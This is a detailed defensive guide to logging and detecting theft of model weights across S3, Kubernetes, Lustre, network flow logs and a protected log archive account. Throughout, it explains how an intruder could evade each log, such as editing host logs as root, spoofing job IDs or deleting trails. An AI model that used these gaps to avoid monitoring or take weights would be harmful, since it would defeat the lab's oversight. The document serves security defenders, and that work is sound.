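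AWS offers no equivalent log for S3. It says it has designed its systems to keep staff out. According to AWS, its staff cannot log in to the Nitro System, which runs its current virtual machines, or read a customer's memory there, and nobody can extract a readable key from its key management hardware. These claims don't cover S3 itself, which has to decrypt a file to deliver it and, with a bucket key, keeps key material for a time. AWS's list of data event types includes three for a service called SupportAccess, but their descriptions are too short to show what AWS staff activity would appear in a customer's log.

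A lab that doesn't want to depend on any of this can encrypt its checkpoints before uploading them to S3. An employee who read the disks would then still need the key. The lab could use a separate key for each checkpoint and have the key management service decrypt that key at each load. The service would then log one `Decrypt` event per load, labelled with the checkpoint's name.

### What it costs

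AWS's command-line tool downloads large files in 8 MiB pieces, so downloading the example lab's full 2 TB checkpoint once takes about 238,000 requests, each of which generates a data event. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so logging the download costs about 24 cents.

A lab with many machines might load the model 1,000 times a day as jobs restart and evaluations run.

| Setup | Data events per day | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
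|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 loads in 8 MiB pieces | 238 million | $238 | $7,153 |
| The same, logged in both the caller's and the owner's account | 477 million | $477 | $14,305 |
| 1,000 loads in 64 MiB pieces, logged once | 30 million | $30 | $894 |

The second row applies to the example lab, because its training account reads from its weight storage account and AWS charges each account for its own copy. Reading in larger pieces saves money without hiding anything important, because every event still contains the file name and the identity. A thief can use pieces of any size, so the number of events alone doesn't reliably measure how much somebody took.

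The lab must also store the logs. If each event takes up about 2,000 bytes, roughly the size of AWS's printed examples, 238 million events come to 477 GB a day. CloudTrail compresses its files, and AWS says the unzipped logs are typically 5 to 10 times larger, so the lab would store 48 to 95 GB a day, or 17 to 35 TB after a year. Keeping a year of logs would cost $400 to $800 a month at S3's standard US price of about $0.023 per GB per month, much less than the charge for generating the events. AWS suggests moving logs after 180 days to its archive storage, which is even cheaper, but an investigator would have to restore them before searching.

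Sending the events directly to CloudWatch Logs would cost about $333 a day instead of $238, on the same assumptions. AWS charges $0.75 per uncompressed GB for delivery and ingestion combined. It recommends CloudWatch Logs to customers who can no longer sign up for CloudTrail Lake.

Logging key use can become expensive when the events are recorded more than once. The first copy of management events, including `Decrypt`, is free, but each further copy costs $2.00 per 100,000 events, 20 times the price of data events. If the lab has both an organization trail and a separate trail in the same account, and has left bucket keys off, a second copy of the `Decrypt` events for 1,000 loads a day would cost $4,768 a day, or $143,000 a month. The lab should keep these events in only one of the two trails.

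A lab can save the most on data events by logging only the buckets that hold the weights, because training data often consists of a huge number of small files. If the lab's other buckets generate 2 billion data events a day, logging everything once would cost about $67,000 a month. Logging only the weight buckets would cost $7,153, or 89 percent less.

Somebody could move the weights into a bucket that the lab doesn't log and download them from there. One remedy is to log all current and future buckets in the weight storage account, so that nobody has to maintain a list of buckets, and to keep training data out of that account. In the training and research accounts, the lab could log only writes. This should be cheap, because training jobs read far more often than they write. The logs would show a large set of files arriving in an unusual place. They would also record a job in those accounts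 writing to an outsider's bucket, because the caller's account gets a copy of the event.

### Why five-minute summaries aren't enough

In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced aggregated events, which condense data events into summaries that each cover five minutes. AWS's *Aggregating data events* gives an example of one summary covering 1,000 `PutObject` calls, with 800 in one bucket, 150 in a second and 50 in a third. Customers can request summaries by action, resource or user.

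The summaries add to the cost of data events, because AWS requires data events to be on already and charges another $0.03 per 100,000 events to analyse them. That comes to $72 a day for the lab's 1,000 loads. The lab can save money afterwards by sending only the summaries to a security monitoring product that charges by volume.

The summaries leave out too much for an investigation. AWS's examples include neither file names nor byte counts, so they could not show whether somebody read the newest checkpoint or an old test model. The summaries also count each property separately, so one that lists two users and two network addresses doesn't show which user came from which address. The figures are not final either, because AWS may deliver a summary late or recalculate it.

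Summaries could also hide a theft among normal activity. At 1,000 loads a day, the lab's machines load the model three or four times in an average five-minute window. A thief who copied the model once under the training role would add one load to that window's count, an increase that could easily be normal variation.

AWS released a detector for unusual data events at the same time, but it measures call rates only for writes, so a thief who downloaded every checkpoint in the bucket wouldn't trigger it. It does count failed reads, so it might detect an intruder trying to read many files without permission.

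## Logging what happens to weights on the training cluster

CloudTrail records requests to AWS's API, so it records little of what happens to a checkpoint after a training job fetches it from S3. The job may save the checkpoint to a file system shared across the cluster, copy parts of it to a local disk, and load it into GPU memory, all without calling the API. A job also typically writes each new checkpoint to the shared file system first, so the newest one may not have reached S3 yet.

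Suppose an intruder with a researcher's login opens a shell in a running training job, copies a checkpoint from the shared file system and sends it to an outside server. This theft generates no S3 data event. Other logs could record each step, but most are off by default, and the intruder may be able to alter the ones on the training machine.

### Opening a shell in a training job

Many labs run their jobs in containers, which are isolated packages of software, and use Kubernetes to assign the containers to machines. Kubernetes has its own API, separate from AWS's, and can log the requests that API receives. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, these records show who did what in the cluster, when, and from where. They would show the intruder starting a job or using `kubectl exec` to open a shell in one.

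Kubernetes audit logs would not show what an intruder typed after opening a shell. CNCF's *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gives the example of an engineer who opens a shell to fix a payment application and deletes an important file. The audit log shows that the session began, but investigators can't tell from it whether the engineer made a mistake or somebody else used the engineer's credentials maliciously.

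The Security Profiles Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, can record the commands that users run in a shell. When somebody requests a shell, the add-on puts the request's ID into the session's environment, a set of values that programs pass on to the programs they start. The Linux kernel then logs each new process on the machine, and the add-on looks up the full command and the request ID. An investigator can look up that ID in the Kubernetes audit log to find the user's name.

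CNCF calls the result an unalterable record, which seems too strong. The add-on reads from the machine's own audit file, so an intruder with root (administrator) rights could change the record before it leaves the machine. The recommended filters also keep only entries that contain a request ID, so an intruder who starts a program with an empty environment might keep it out of the log even without root.

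The add-on logs when programs start, but not which files they read. If the intruder copies the checkpoint with `cp`, the log will include the file's name, but if they start Python and open the file from there, the log may show only that Python started. Privileged debugging containers also need a separate setting, available for the CRI-O container software from version 1.33.

Not every platform turns on the basic Kubernetes log by default. Kubermatic's *Audit Logging* says the company's platform leaves it off because it takes extra memory and storage. The log comes from the Kubernetes API server rather than the training machines, so root on a training machine isn't enough to edit it, but an API server administrator could turn it off.

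### Jobs and login sessions

A job scheduler such as Slurm records who submitted each job, which machines it ran on, and when it started and finished. These records help an investigator identify whose jobs were running on a machine during a suspicious transfer. They don't show which files a job read, so they wouldn't reveal a copying step that a thief added to an otherwise normal job. The scheduler's administrators could also alter the records.

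Lustre, a file system common on large clusters, can count file operations for each job. This feature is off by default, and it takes the job's ID from the environment of the user's own process. A thief could change the ID so that their reads of the weights count towards a colleague's job.

Researchers also log in to machines directly. On AWS they can use Session Manager, which opens a shell through AWS's API. AWS's *Logging session activity* explains that CloudTrail captures those API calls. A separate setting saves what happens in the session, but not for sessions that use port forwarding or SSH, the standard encrypted login, because AWS only passes along the encrypted data.

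According to Securosis' *Enabling Logs in Session Manager*, a program on the machine itself probably writes the session log, which fits AWS's advice that the machine's role needs permission to use the key that encrypts the log. If so, someone with root access could interfere with the log before delivery. An intruder may not need root, because users can keep a password out of the log by turning off the display of typed text, and the same method might hide other input.

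Notebooks, which let researchers run code in a web browser, are another way into the cluster. In *Audit user activity*, a thread on the forum for the notebook software Jupyter, one user's logging captured commands from an ordinary shell but nothing from the notebook's terminal. Another participant advised against logging in Jupyter at all, since users can modify its code to emit false records, and recommended logging in the operating system and denying users root access.

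### How long host logs stay exposed

Linux can log each new process and, if the lab adds a rule, each program that opens a file in a chosen directory. A rule covering the checkpoint directory could record the intruder opening the file from Python. But anyone with root access can remove the rule, stop the logging program, or edit any records still on the machine.

The machine could avoid this exposure by sending every record to safe storage before continuing, but that would slow it down prohibitively, according to *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022). Existing systems instead collect records in batches and protect them later, for example after tens of seconds.

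HARDLOG uses a separate audit device to shorten the delay. The machine must store the logs on the device before a security-critical event can go ahead, while records of routine events can follow slightly later. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) gives HARDLOG's delay as 15 milliseconds, the shortest of the earlier systems it discusses that batch logs in the machine's memory. Even so, the paper found that existing demonstration attacks on the Linux kernel, which were not designed for speed, could tamper with all the logs still exposed. The paper's own system, HitchHiker, protects the batches by switching the permissions on the memory that holds them.

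If log records take 30 seconds to leave the machine, a thief copying at 100 gigabits per second could take 375 GB of the example lab's model before the first record gets out. If they take 15 milliseconds, the thief could take less than 0.2 GB. Copying the whole model takes 160 seconds, so with either delay, records from the start of the copying should leave the machine before the copying finishes. An intruder with root can get around this by erasing the record of how they became root, stopping the logging program, and only then copying the weights. A short delay matters mostly because it makes erasing that record harder.

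Other systems make tampering detectable instead of preventing it. KennyLoggings adds a cryptographic tag to every record, which increases storage by 5 percent and running time by 40 percent, according to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025). It also keeps about 3.2 MB of secret keys in kernel memory. QuickLog2 combines the tags for a batch of records into one. This makes checking more efficient, but a failed check doesn't reveal which record somebody changed. Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020), who built a detection system called Custos, argued that earlier methods did not scale well enough for system logs.

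A 40 percent slowdown would be unacceptable for a large training run. The actual slowdown might be much smaller, because training spends most of its time on GPU calculations that generate no audit records, but a lab would have to measure it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* also warns that tamper-evident systems often drop large volumes of records under heavy load. An intruder could try to trigger such losses by starting thousands of harmless processes just before copying the weights.

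A lab that rents its machines usually can't attach an audit device to them. The lab can instead send host logs off the machines in small, frequent batches and give root access to as few people as possible. It should also collect logs from systems outside the training machines, such as the file servers and the network.

### What Lustre records

In Lustre, separate servers hold the files, and the training machines connect to them as clients. To open a file, a client contacts a metadata server, which keeps track of file names and permissions and can write a changelog, a list of file system events. Like Exchange Online's log of mailbox access, the changelog doesn't depend on the intruder's machine.

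Lustre's changelog is off by default. It starts when an administrator registers a program to read it, but it still leaves out file opens and denied opens. According to Lustre's operations manual, the administrator has to add these record types separately. An entry for an open includes the time, the file's identifier, the user and group numbers, the client's network address, and whether the user opened the file for reading or writing, but not how much the user read.

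The manual describes three limits that could hide a theft:

- Lustre records an open only once for each user and group until that user closes the file, unless the type of access changes. If every training job runs as the same user and one job has the checkpoint open, a thief acting as that user may generate no new entry.
- It records at most one denied open per user and file every 60 seconds, unless the administrator changes the interval.
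- Administrators can exempt groups of machines, such as backup machines, to keep the log small. A thief on an exempt machine leaves no entry.

Giving each person and job a separate user ID would help with the first problem. However, someone with root on a training machine can switch to another user before opening the file, so the client's network address may be better evidence than the user ID.

Someone who administers the Lustre servers can change which events the changelog includes, exempt more machines, or unregister the reader, which clears its records. A separate command clears old entries. The manual's examples run it from an ordinary client prompt rather than on the metadata server, so a lab should test whether root on a training machine can use it. Promptly copying the entries elsewhere reduces the damage in either case.

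Some of the overhead figures come from *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017), a presentation by an engineer at the storage company DDN. In his test, reading 10,000 files added 20,000 entries to the changelog, and he advised allowing 125 bytes for each entry. With 32 client machines working at once, writing the changelog became the bottleneck. He suggested putting the changelog on a separate device or in memory for workloads that open and create a lot of files.

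Loading weights should be much less demanding, because a checkpoint consists of relatively few large files. If the example lab split its checkpoint into 1,000 files and loaded it 1,000 times a day, the changelog would grow by at most 250 MB a day. The same loads from S3 would produce about 477 GB of uncompressed events. Training data with millions of small files would add far more to the changelog, so the lab could keep the weights on a separate file system.

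### What managed Lustre leaves out

All of this assumes that the lab runs its own Lustre servers. Cloud providers also sell managed versions, such as AWS's FSx for Lustre, which save work and can be very fast. But the provider runs the metadata server, so the customer can't simply turn on the changelog with the manual's commands.

CloudTrail records every call to the API of FSx for Lustre, such as `CreateFileSystem`, according to AWS (2025). A program that opens a checkpoint on the file system makes no such call, so CloudTrail does not record it. FSx for Lustre's own logs cover only errors and warnings about moving data to and from linked storage, according to AWS's *Logging with Amazon CloudWatch Logs*. These logs are on by default if the customer creates the file system in the web console, and off by default if the customer uses the command line or the API.

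The other managed versions have the same gap. Google Cloud's *Audit logging* lists records for creating, changing and deleting a Lustre file system, and for importing and exporting data, but none for opening a file. Exports count as Data Access events, so the lab has to turn on logging for them. Requests to create or change a "mirror" generate no audit log, so a lab should find out whether a mirror could copy its weights elsewhere.

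Microsoft's audit table for Azure Managed Lustre covers privileged operations on the file system. It has columns for the caller, the operation and the result, but none for a file name. Oracle's *File Storage with Lustre Events* lists events only for creating, updating, moving and deleting a file system.

Providers offer file-level logs on some other storage products. AWS's *Auditing file access* describes them for its NetApp ONTAP file systems, and its *Managing file access auditing* describes them for its Windows file servers, where they are off by default in the console. Among parallel file systems, IBM's Spectrum Scale can log each file open and close, according to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*. A lab that uses managed Lustre for speed therefore lacks a file-level record it could get from other storage, and has to rely more on host and network logs.

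### Data leaving over the network

A flow log summarizes network traffic. On AWS, each entry gives the source and destination addresses, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. The log doesn't include the content of the traffic, so it can't show that the data was a model. But if a training machine sent 2 TB to an unfamiliar address, the lab would have good reason to investigate.

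AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs* describes flow logs as a feature that customers set up themselves. On current machines, each entry covers a minute or less. A thief who spread the 2 TB over 30 days would send only about 46 MB a minute, so the lab should also add up the traffic to each destination over days and weeks. If the thief uploaded the weights to an S3 bucket, the flow log would show one of S3's shared addresses, not which bucket received them.

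AWS generates flow logs outside the training machine, so root access to that machine isn't enough to edit them. Someone with rights over the network settings can delete a flow log, but this requires a call to AWS's API. Innocent deletions are likely from time to time, because the lab can't add a field to an existing flow log and has to delete it and create another, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*.

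AWS also warns that the logs may skip some entries because of internal errors or limited capacity, and that they leave out several kinds of traffic, including requests to the instance metadata address. Programs on a machine use that address to fetch the temporary credentials for its role, so an intruder could steal those credentials without creating a flow log entry.

The flow log also omits name lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS server, which turns names such as `example.com` into network addresses. A log of these lookups can show which outside site a machine was about to contact, even if the address later belongs to someone else. If the lab runs its own DNS server, the flow log includes the traffic to it, and the server can log the names. Thieves sometimes hide stolen data inside lookups, but this is a poor way to take a large model, because 2 TB at 200 bytes per lookup would need 10 billion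 lookups.

The lab can also make all outgoing connections pass through an egress proxy, a server that forwards traffic to the outside. The proxy can log the destination's name, the amount of data and, if users have to sign in, the person or job responsible. It usually can't record the file names in an encrypted upload unless it also decrypts the traffic. The proxy has to be the only way out, because a connection that bypasses it leaves no entry in its log. Someone with root access to a training machine can't change that log, but the proxy's administrators can.

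### Traffic between GPUs

Machines in a large training job constantly exchange data over a fast network, such as AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). Programs that use EFA bypass the operating system's kernel, as Tutorials Dojo's *Elastic Fabric Adapter* explains, so a host log of system calls may not record each transfer.

EFA traffic appears in flow logs, according to AWS's *Monitor an Elastic Fabric Adapter on Amazon EC2*. The entries identify each end by its hardware (MAC) address and leave the port numbers blank. To interpret the entries later, the lab needs a record of which machine had which address. Copying weights to another machine in the cluster would still be hard to spot, because normal training moves huge amounts of similar data between the same machines.

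EFA's driver also counts the bytes that each machine sends and receives. The counts start again when the driver resets, so a root user could probably erase them by resetting it. AWS (2025) added five more counters, but they track lost packets and faulty connections, so they would be of little use in a theft investigation. Labs that run Kubernetes on AWS can send the byte counts to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which keeps a copy off the machine.

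The flow log doesn't record data that GPUs exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between them, because that traffic doesn't pass through an EFA device. A thief would still need a route other than NVLink to get the weights out of the cluster.

### Audit logs on a specialised GPU cloud

Some labs rent GPUs from specialised companies instead of the three large clouds. One of these companies, CoreWeave, offers logs of object reads, but as of October 2026, its *Audit logging* describes the feature as in limited availability. To turn on the logs, a customer has to ask the support team for access, give CoreWeave's logging service permission to write to a new bucket, wait for CoreWeave to finish the setup, and then choose which events to log.

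If the customer turns on read logging for the whole organization, read logging applies only to buckets created afterwards. A lab that overlooked this could have no read log for the older bucket that holds its weights. CoreWeave bundles the events at least every 15 minutes, while AWS delivers them in about five minutes on average. CoreWeave logs an event when somebody disables audit logging.

Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure can turn on the equivalent logs without contacting support, so the large providers are ahead on availability.

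In August 2025, CoreWeave also introduced a dashboard of Kubernetes audit logs that customers can filter, according to its *Kubernetes Audit Logs*. In March 2026, it released a tool for controlling and auditing its employees' access to a customer's Kubernetes environment, similar in purpose to Google Cloud's Access Transparency and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox. Since June 2026, customers have been able to configure CoreWeave's Telemetry Relay without help from its staff. The relay forwards monitoring data to other systems.

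Smaller general-purpose cloud providers are also still adding audit logs. Akamai's *Audit logs now in Limited Availability* (December 2025) announced records of configuration activity for services including object storage. These records wouldn't normally show someone reading a stored file.

### Which log would show each route

The table assumes the lab trains on AWS. A "yes" means the record exists without any action by the lab, though it may expire or be alterable.

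| Route | Log that would show it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading weights from S3 | CloudTrail data events | No |
| Opening a checkpoint on the lab's own Lustre servers | Lustre changelog with file opens included | No |
| Opening a checkpoint on FSx for Lustre | Host file auditing on the client machine | No |
| Exporting files from FSx for Lustre through its API | CloudTrail management events | Yes |
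| Copying files from a shell in a container | Kubernetes audit log for the start of the session; host process log for the commands | Depends on the platform; no for the commands |
| Copying files in a Session Manager session | CloudTrail for the start of the session; session log for its contents | Yes for the start; no for the contents |
| Saving weights from GPU memory to a local disk | Host process and file auditing, if its rules cover the program or directory | No |
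| Taking a snapshot of a machine's virtual disk | CloudTrail management events | Yes |
| Sending weights to an outside server | Flow log for the address and volume; egress proxy log for the name | No |
| Uploading weights to an outsider's S3 bucket | CloudTrail data events in the caller's account, if the caller uses the lab's credentials; flow log for the volume | No |
| Moving weights to another machine over EFA | Flow log, by hardware address | No |
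| Hiding weights in name lookups | DNS query log | No |

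## Sending all logs to an isolated account

Logs that could reveal a theft of weights come from several places, including S3, the training machines and the network, and an administrator of the source system can often delete them. The lab can protect itself by quickly copying each log to the log archive account and making sure that nobody who can reach the weights can change the copies.

### Setting up the archive on AWS

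A trail can't deliver anything until it has a bucket, so the archive comes first. AWS recommends this order:

1. In the log archive account, create an S3 bucket for the logs.
2. Write a bucket policy that lets CloudTrail add files, and make the log archive account the owner of those files.
3. In the same account and Region, create an encryption key for the bucket.
4. From the management account, which governs all the others, create an organization trail that records every account and delivers to the bucket.
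5. Add service control policies to protect the logs and the trail. These policies limit what even an administrator can do in the accounts below the management account.

The lab should create the bucket in the log archive account and select it by name when creating the trail. AWS's *Creating a trail for your organization in the console* confirms that the bucket and the key can both belong to another account. The CloudTrail console also offers to create a bucket along with the trail, but by default only the management account has access to an organization trail's bucket, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. If the lab used that bucket, the people who control the trail would also control the logs.

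CloudTrail writes logs for every AWS customer. If the bucket policy let CloudTrail write without further conditions, a stranger who knew the bucket's name might be able to point their own trail at it and fill it with misleading logs. AWS's example policy prevents this with the `aws:SourceArn` condition, which contains the full name of one trail, so CloudTrail can add files only on behalf of that trail. AWS Control Tower, a service that sets up groups of accounts, uses a looser condition that accepts logs from any account in the organization, as AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket policy in the audit account* explains. Naming the trail is better for a lab, since an intruder might already administer one of its accounts.

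The example policy lets CloudTrail write logs but doesn't forbid others from writing, so an archive administrator whose own role includes write permission could add a forged log file. To prevent this, the lab can add a statement that denies writes to every caller except AWS's own services. In AWS, a denial overrides any permission. The administrator could still edit the policy, but that would create a management event.

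The lab then creates the trail from the management account. With the command-line tool, it runs `create-trail` with the options `--is-organization-trail` and `--is-multi-region-trail`. Without the second option, the trail records only one Region. The lab also has to add `--enable-log-file-validation`, because the command leaves validation off by default and the lab needs it later to prove that nobody altered the log files. The command doesn't start the trail, so the lab then has to run `start-logging`.

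Some AWS Regions, such as Spain, are off until a customer enables them in each account. If the lab makes one of these the trail's home Region, accounts that haven't enabled that Region will send nothing to the trail. Choosing a Region that is on by default avoids the problem. AWS also runs a few separate partitions of its cloud, and each one needs its own trail.

### Choosing data events for every account at once

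An organization trail applies the same data event settings to all accounts, which makes it harder to log all data events in the weight storage account but only write events in the others. AWS's listed filters include the bucket's full name and the caller's identity but not the account that owns the bucket, and the full name doesn't contain an account number.

One solution is to start the name of every bucket in the weight storage account with the same prefix, such as `lab-weights-`. The trail can then log all activity in buckets with that prefix and only write activity in other buckets. A service control policy can block new buckets in that account if their names lack the prefix. The console lists only the management account's buckets, so the lab has to type in the prefix.

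### Checking that new accounts join

When an account joins the organization, AWS adds the trail to it and starts logging automatically. But AWS adds the trail even if logs can't be delivered, for example because the bucket policy is wrong or CloudTrail can't use the key. So an account can list the trail even when no logs are arriving.

A better test is to create an empty account, make a few API calls from it, and check the archive for a folder labelled with its account number. The calls are necessary because CloudTrail writes no file for an account without activity, according to AWS's FAQ. A new organization trail may take up to 24 hours to reach every account and Region, so a missing folder on the first day isn't necessarily a fault.

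Later changes also take time to spread. Until they do, CloudTrail follows the previous settings, according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail*. A lab that has just turned on data events should read a test file in the bucket and wait for the read to appear in the log before moving any weights there.

The trail covers only accounts in the organization. If a researcher opens a separate AWS account with a company card, the archive receives no logs from it. If an account leaves the organization, its old logs stay in the archive, but the archive stops receiving new ones.

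### What member account administrators can see and change

An administrator of the training account can see the organization trail in the console and through commands such as `describe-trails`, but AWS doesn't let them delete it, turn it off or change which events it records. They also can't read the archived files unless the lab adds permission.

An honest engineer who can see that log delivery is failing could report the fault, but an intruder with the same access could wait for a failure and act while it lasts. The lab should therefore monitor delivery errors itself rather than rely on engineers to report them.

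A member account can leave its AWS organization by calling `LeaveOrganization`, although AWS says only the management account can remove a member account. Leaving would end the account's logging to the archive, so the lab should block that call with a service control policy.

### Who still has power over the logs

Some people outside the member accounts can still interfere with the trail or the archive.

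| Role | What the person could do to the logs | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Management account administrator | Change or delete the trail; remove an account from the organization | Require two people to sign in, and run nothing else in the account |
| Delegated administrator | Change or delete the trail | Appoint none, or use an account that holds neither weights nor logs |
| Key administrator | Stop delivery by blocking CloudTrail's use of the key; make old logs unreadable by deleting it | Give the key and the bucket to different people |
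| Archive administrator | Change the bucket policy; delete files that nothing has locked | Give this person no access to the weights |
| Weight storage administrator | Nothing in the archive, if the lab has set it up correctly | Give this person no role in the management, key or archive accounts |

A delegated administrator is a member account that the management account appoints to manage the organization's trails. According to AWS, an organization can have up to three, and the management account still owns any trail they create. Delegated administrators let the security team do its daily work without signing in to the management account. But anyone who takes over one of these accounts can turn off logging for the whole lab, so appointing all three without a clear need would be a mistake.

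The management account is the biggest risk. When it creates an account, AWS by default adds a role there, `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`, that gives the management account's administrators full control. An administrator could use this role to read the weights in one account and then delete the record of that access in another. Service control policies wouldn't stop the administrator for long, because the management account can remove those policies. The lab should delete the default role from the weight storage and archive accounts. It can also give the management account's password to one person and the device for the second sign-in step to another.

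Whoever runs the lab's single sign-on needs similar limits, since they may be able to give themselves any role in the table. The lab should also check who has AWS's ready-made permission policy `AWSCloudTrail_FullAccess`. AWS warns that the policy lets people disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions, and recommends giving it to as few people as possible.

As with the weights, reading encrypted logs requires both the file and the key, according to AWS's *Security OU*. AWS's setup steps put the key in the archive account, so the same administrator may control both the key and the logs. Moving the key to another account would separate them, but the lab would have one more account to protect. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, which gives someone else time to cancel the deletion.

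A lab of ten people can't assign a different person to each role. It could combine the key, archive and trail roles and still keep the most important separation, between people who can alter the logs and people who can reach the weights.

### What Google Cloud and Azure leave uncollected

Google Cloud's closest equivalent to the organization trail is an aggregated sink. An administrator creates the sink at the top of the organization and sets it to include everything below. Google Cloud then routes matching entries from every project, including new ones, to a central destination. Project administrators can't edit the sink because it doesn't belong to their projects.

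A sink can route only the entries that Google Cloud generates, so it collects no record of somebody reading the weights unless the lab has turned on Data Access logs. The lab should turn them on for the whole organization so that a project administrator can't turn them off for one project. It should also check whether any users are exempt from these logs, since Google Cloud allows exemptions. The sink doesn't collect entries generated before it was created or entries that its filters exclude. If it sends logs to another project, the lab also has to give its service account permission to write there.

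Azure takes more work because no single setting covers everything. Each resource needs its own diagnostic setting, which specifies the logs to send and their destination. Each subscription needs another for its activity log, and Entra ID needs one for sign-ins. A new storage account starts without a diagnostic setting, so Azure doesn't log reads of its files until somebody adds one.

Azure Policy, a service that enforces rules across subscriptions, can add the settings to new resources automatically. Resources that existed before the rule need a separate remediation task. An administrator of the weight storage subscription may be able to delete the settings, whereas an AWS member account can't delete an organization trail. If the lab archives logs in Azure storage accounts, Microsoft requires each account to be in the same region as the resource whose logs it stores. A lab with weights in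 three regions therefore needs at least three storage accounts.

### Logs from training machines

A training machine should be able to add entries to a log but not change or remove them. For functions that write to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's *Security Best Practices for CloudWatch Logs* lists three permissions as the minimum: creating a log group, creating a log stream within it, and adding entries. The same three are enough for a logging program on a training machine. An intruder with root could use them to send false entries, but not to delete entries that had already left the machine.

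The entries first reach a log group in the training account. A subscription can then pass each new entry to a destination in the archive account, which saves it to a bucket. The log group and the destination must be in the same Region, according to AWS's *Cross-account cross-Region subscriptions*. The archive account can accept entries from the whole organization, so the lab doesn't have to add each new account by hand.

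An administrator of the training account could delete the subscription or the log group. Entries already archived would survive, but new ones would stop arriving. A service control policy could deny both deletions to everyone below the management account.

Uploading host logs straight to S3 carries a different risk, because permission to write a file also allows replacing a file of the same name. Unless the bucket keeps old versions, an intruder on a training machine could overwrite yesterday's log with an empty file. The lab can instead have the machines upload to a separate receiving bucket, and have a program in the archive account copy each new file under a unique name.

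For AWS's own services, the lab can turn on log collection across the organization with a single rule. AWS's *Telemetry enablement rules* lists flow logs, DNS lookups and the audit log of EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, among the sources. The initial search for resources without logging can take up to 24 hours. If rules conflict, AWS applies none of them, so adding a conflicting rule by mistake could leave new clusters without logs. A change to a rule generally applies only to new resources, so the lab has to check its older clusters separately.

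### Logs from a GPU cloud

CoreWeave saves its audit logs to a bucket that belongs to the customer but sits on CoreWeave's platform. The lab could run a small program in its AWS archive account, give it read-only access to that bucket, and have it copy new files every five minutes. CoreWeave's platform would then hold no AWS credentials, so an intruder there could delete the originals but not the copies.

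CoreWeave bundles events for 15 minutes, and the resulting file could still sit in the customer's bucket for up to five minutes before the program copies it. An intruder with full control of the bucket might be able to delete the file in that time. An event could therefore be up to 20 minutes old, plus the time CoreWeave takes to write the file, before the program copies it.

The lab could also use CoreWeave's Telemetry Relay to forward supported logs as they arrive. This would be faster, but the relay needs credentials for the destination. Those credentials should only let it add entries at a receiving point, with no access to the archive bucket.

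### How long each path takes

| Path | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| CloudTrail to the archive bucket | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed |
| CloudTrail to EventBridge, which passes events to other programs | Near real time, without a figure |
| CloudWatch log group to another account by subscription | Real time, without a figure |
| S3 server access logs | A few hours for most records |
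| CoreWeave audit logs | A bundle at least every 15 minutes |
| Google Cloud sink to Cloud Storage | Hourly batches; the first entries may take 2 to 3 hours |
| Azure diagnostic setting | Up to 90 minutes before a new setting starts sending |

AWS's *CloudTrail supported services and integrations* describes EventBridge as near real time. A lab that wants to interrupt a theft should build its alarms on EventBridge, which is faster than log delivery to the bucket, and keep the logs in the bucket as evidence.

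A five-minute delay is more dangerous for host logs than for CloudTrail, because an intruder may alter or erase the evidence in a host log before it is sent. An intruder in the training account can't edit a CloudTrail event while it waits inside AWS's systems, so the delay just postpones an alarm.

The choice of destination matters most on Google Cloud. A sink can also send entries to Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service, which delivers them without waiting for an hourly batch. The lab can create a separate sink for each purpose.

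### A separate copy for searching

Analysts need to run large searches, try new tools and share results. If they did this in the archive account, many people and programs would need access to it, and each would be another way in for an intruder. AWS advises querying the logs from a separate security tooling account or from outside AWS.

Keeping analysts out of the archive bucket also makes misuse easier to notice. If only CloudTrail and a copying program normally access the bucket, the lab can raise an alert whenever a person does, which it could not do if twenty analysts searched the bucket every day.

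The search copy may also differ from the original. Amazon Security Lake, a service that collects security logs for searching, converts events to a common format and saves them in a different file type. This helps an analyst compare AWS logs with those of other companies, but a hash of the original can't be used to verify the converted file. If an analyst finds a suspicious read, the lab should retrieve the original event from the archive before accusing anyone.

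AWS recommends running Security Lake in the log archive account and giving analysts access from other accounts. A more cautious lab could put the search copy in a separate account so that a mistake in Security Lake's permissions can't expose the archive, though this takes more setup.

The lab can also keep the two copies for different lengths of time, such as 90 days for the searchable copy and several years for the archive. If somebody damages the searchable copy, the lab can rebuild it from the archive.

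### CloudTrail Lake and its replacement

AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers in May 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but it gets only critical bug fixes and security updates. According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, new accounts can still be added to a store set up for a whole organization, but not to one set up for a single account. A lab with only single-account stores would therefore get no Lake records from an account it opened today.

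AWS credits both Lake and CloudWatch, its recommended replacement, with immutability, but the protection isn't identical.

Customers can search events in CloudTrail Lake but can't change them. They can delete the whole event data store, but only after turning off termination protection, which is on by default. AWS keeps a deleted store for seven days, during which the customer can restore it, according to AWS's *Manage event data store lifecycles*. An administrator could therefore still destroy the logs if nobody noticed the deletion and restored the store within that week.

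AWS (2025) introduced a direct route from CloudTrail to CloudWatch in December 2025 and calls the log groups on it immutable. The claim doesn't cover events that reach CloudWatch through a trail. "Immutable" seems to mean only that nobody can edit events, since AWS's guide to leaving CloudTrail Lake ends by having customers delete these same log groups. AWS also lists termination protection for the route but doesn't explain how that fits with the deletion step. A lab should try to delete a log group to see whether the protection prevents it.

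Retention is another weak point. The customer sets how long each log group keeps its events. AWS's *How do I restore or prevent deletion of logs or log groups* warns that, for CloudWatch in general, shortening this period permanently deletes the older logs. If this also applies to log groups on the direct route, someone could destroy most of the record by changing the period from a year to a day, without editing an event or deleting a group.

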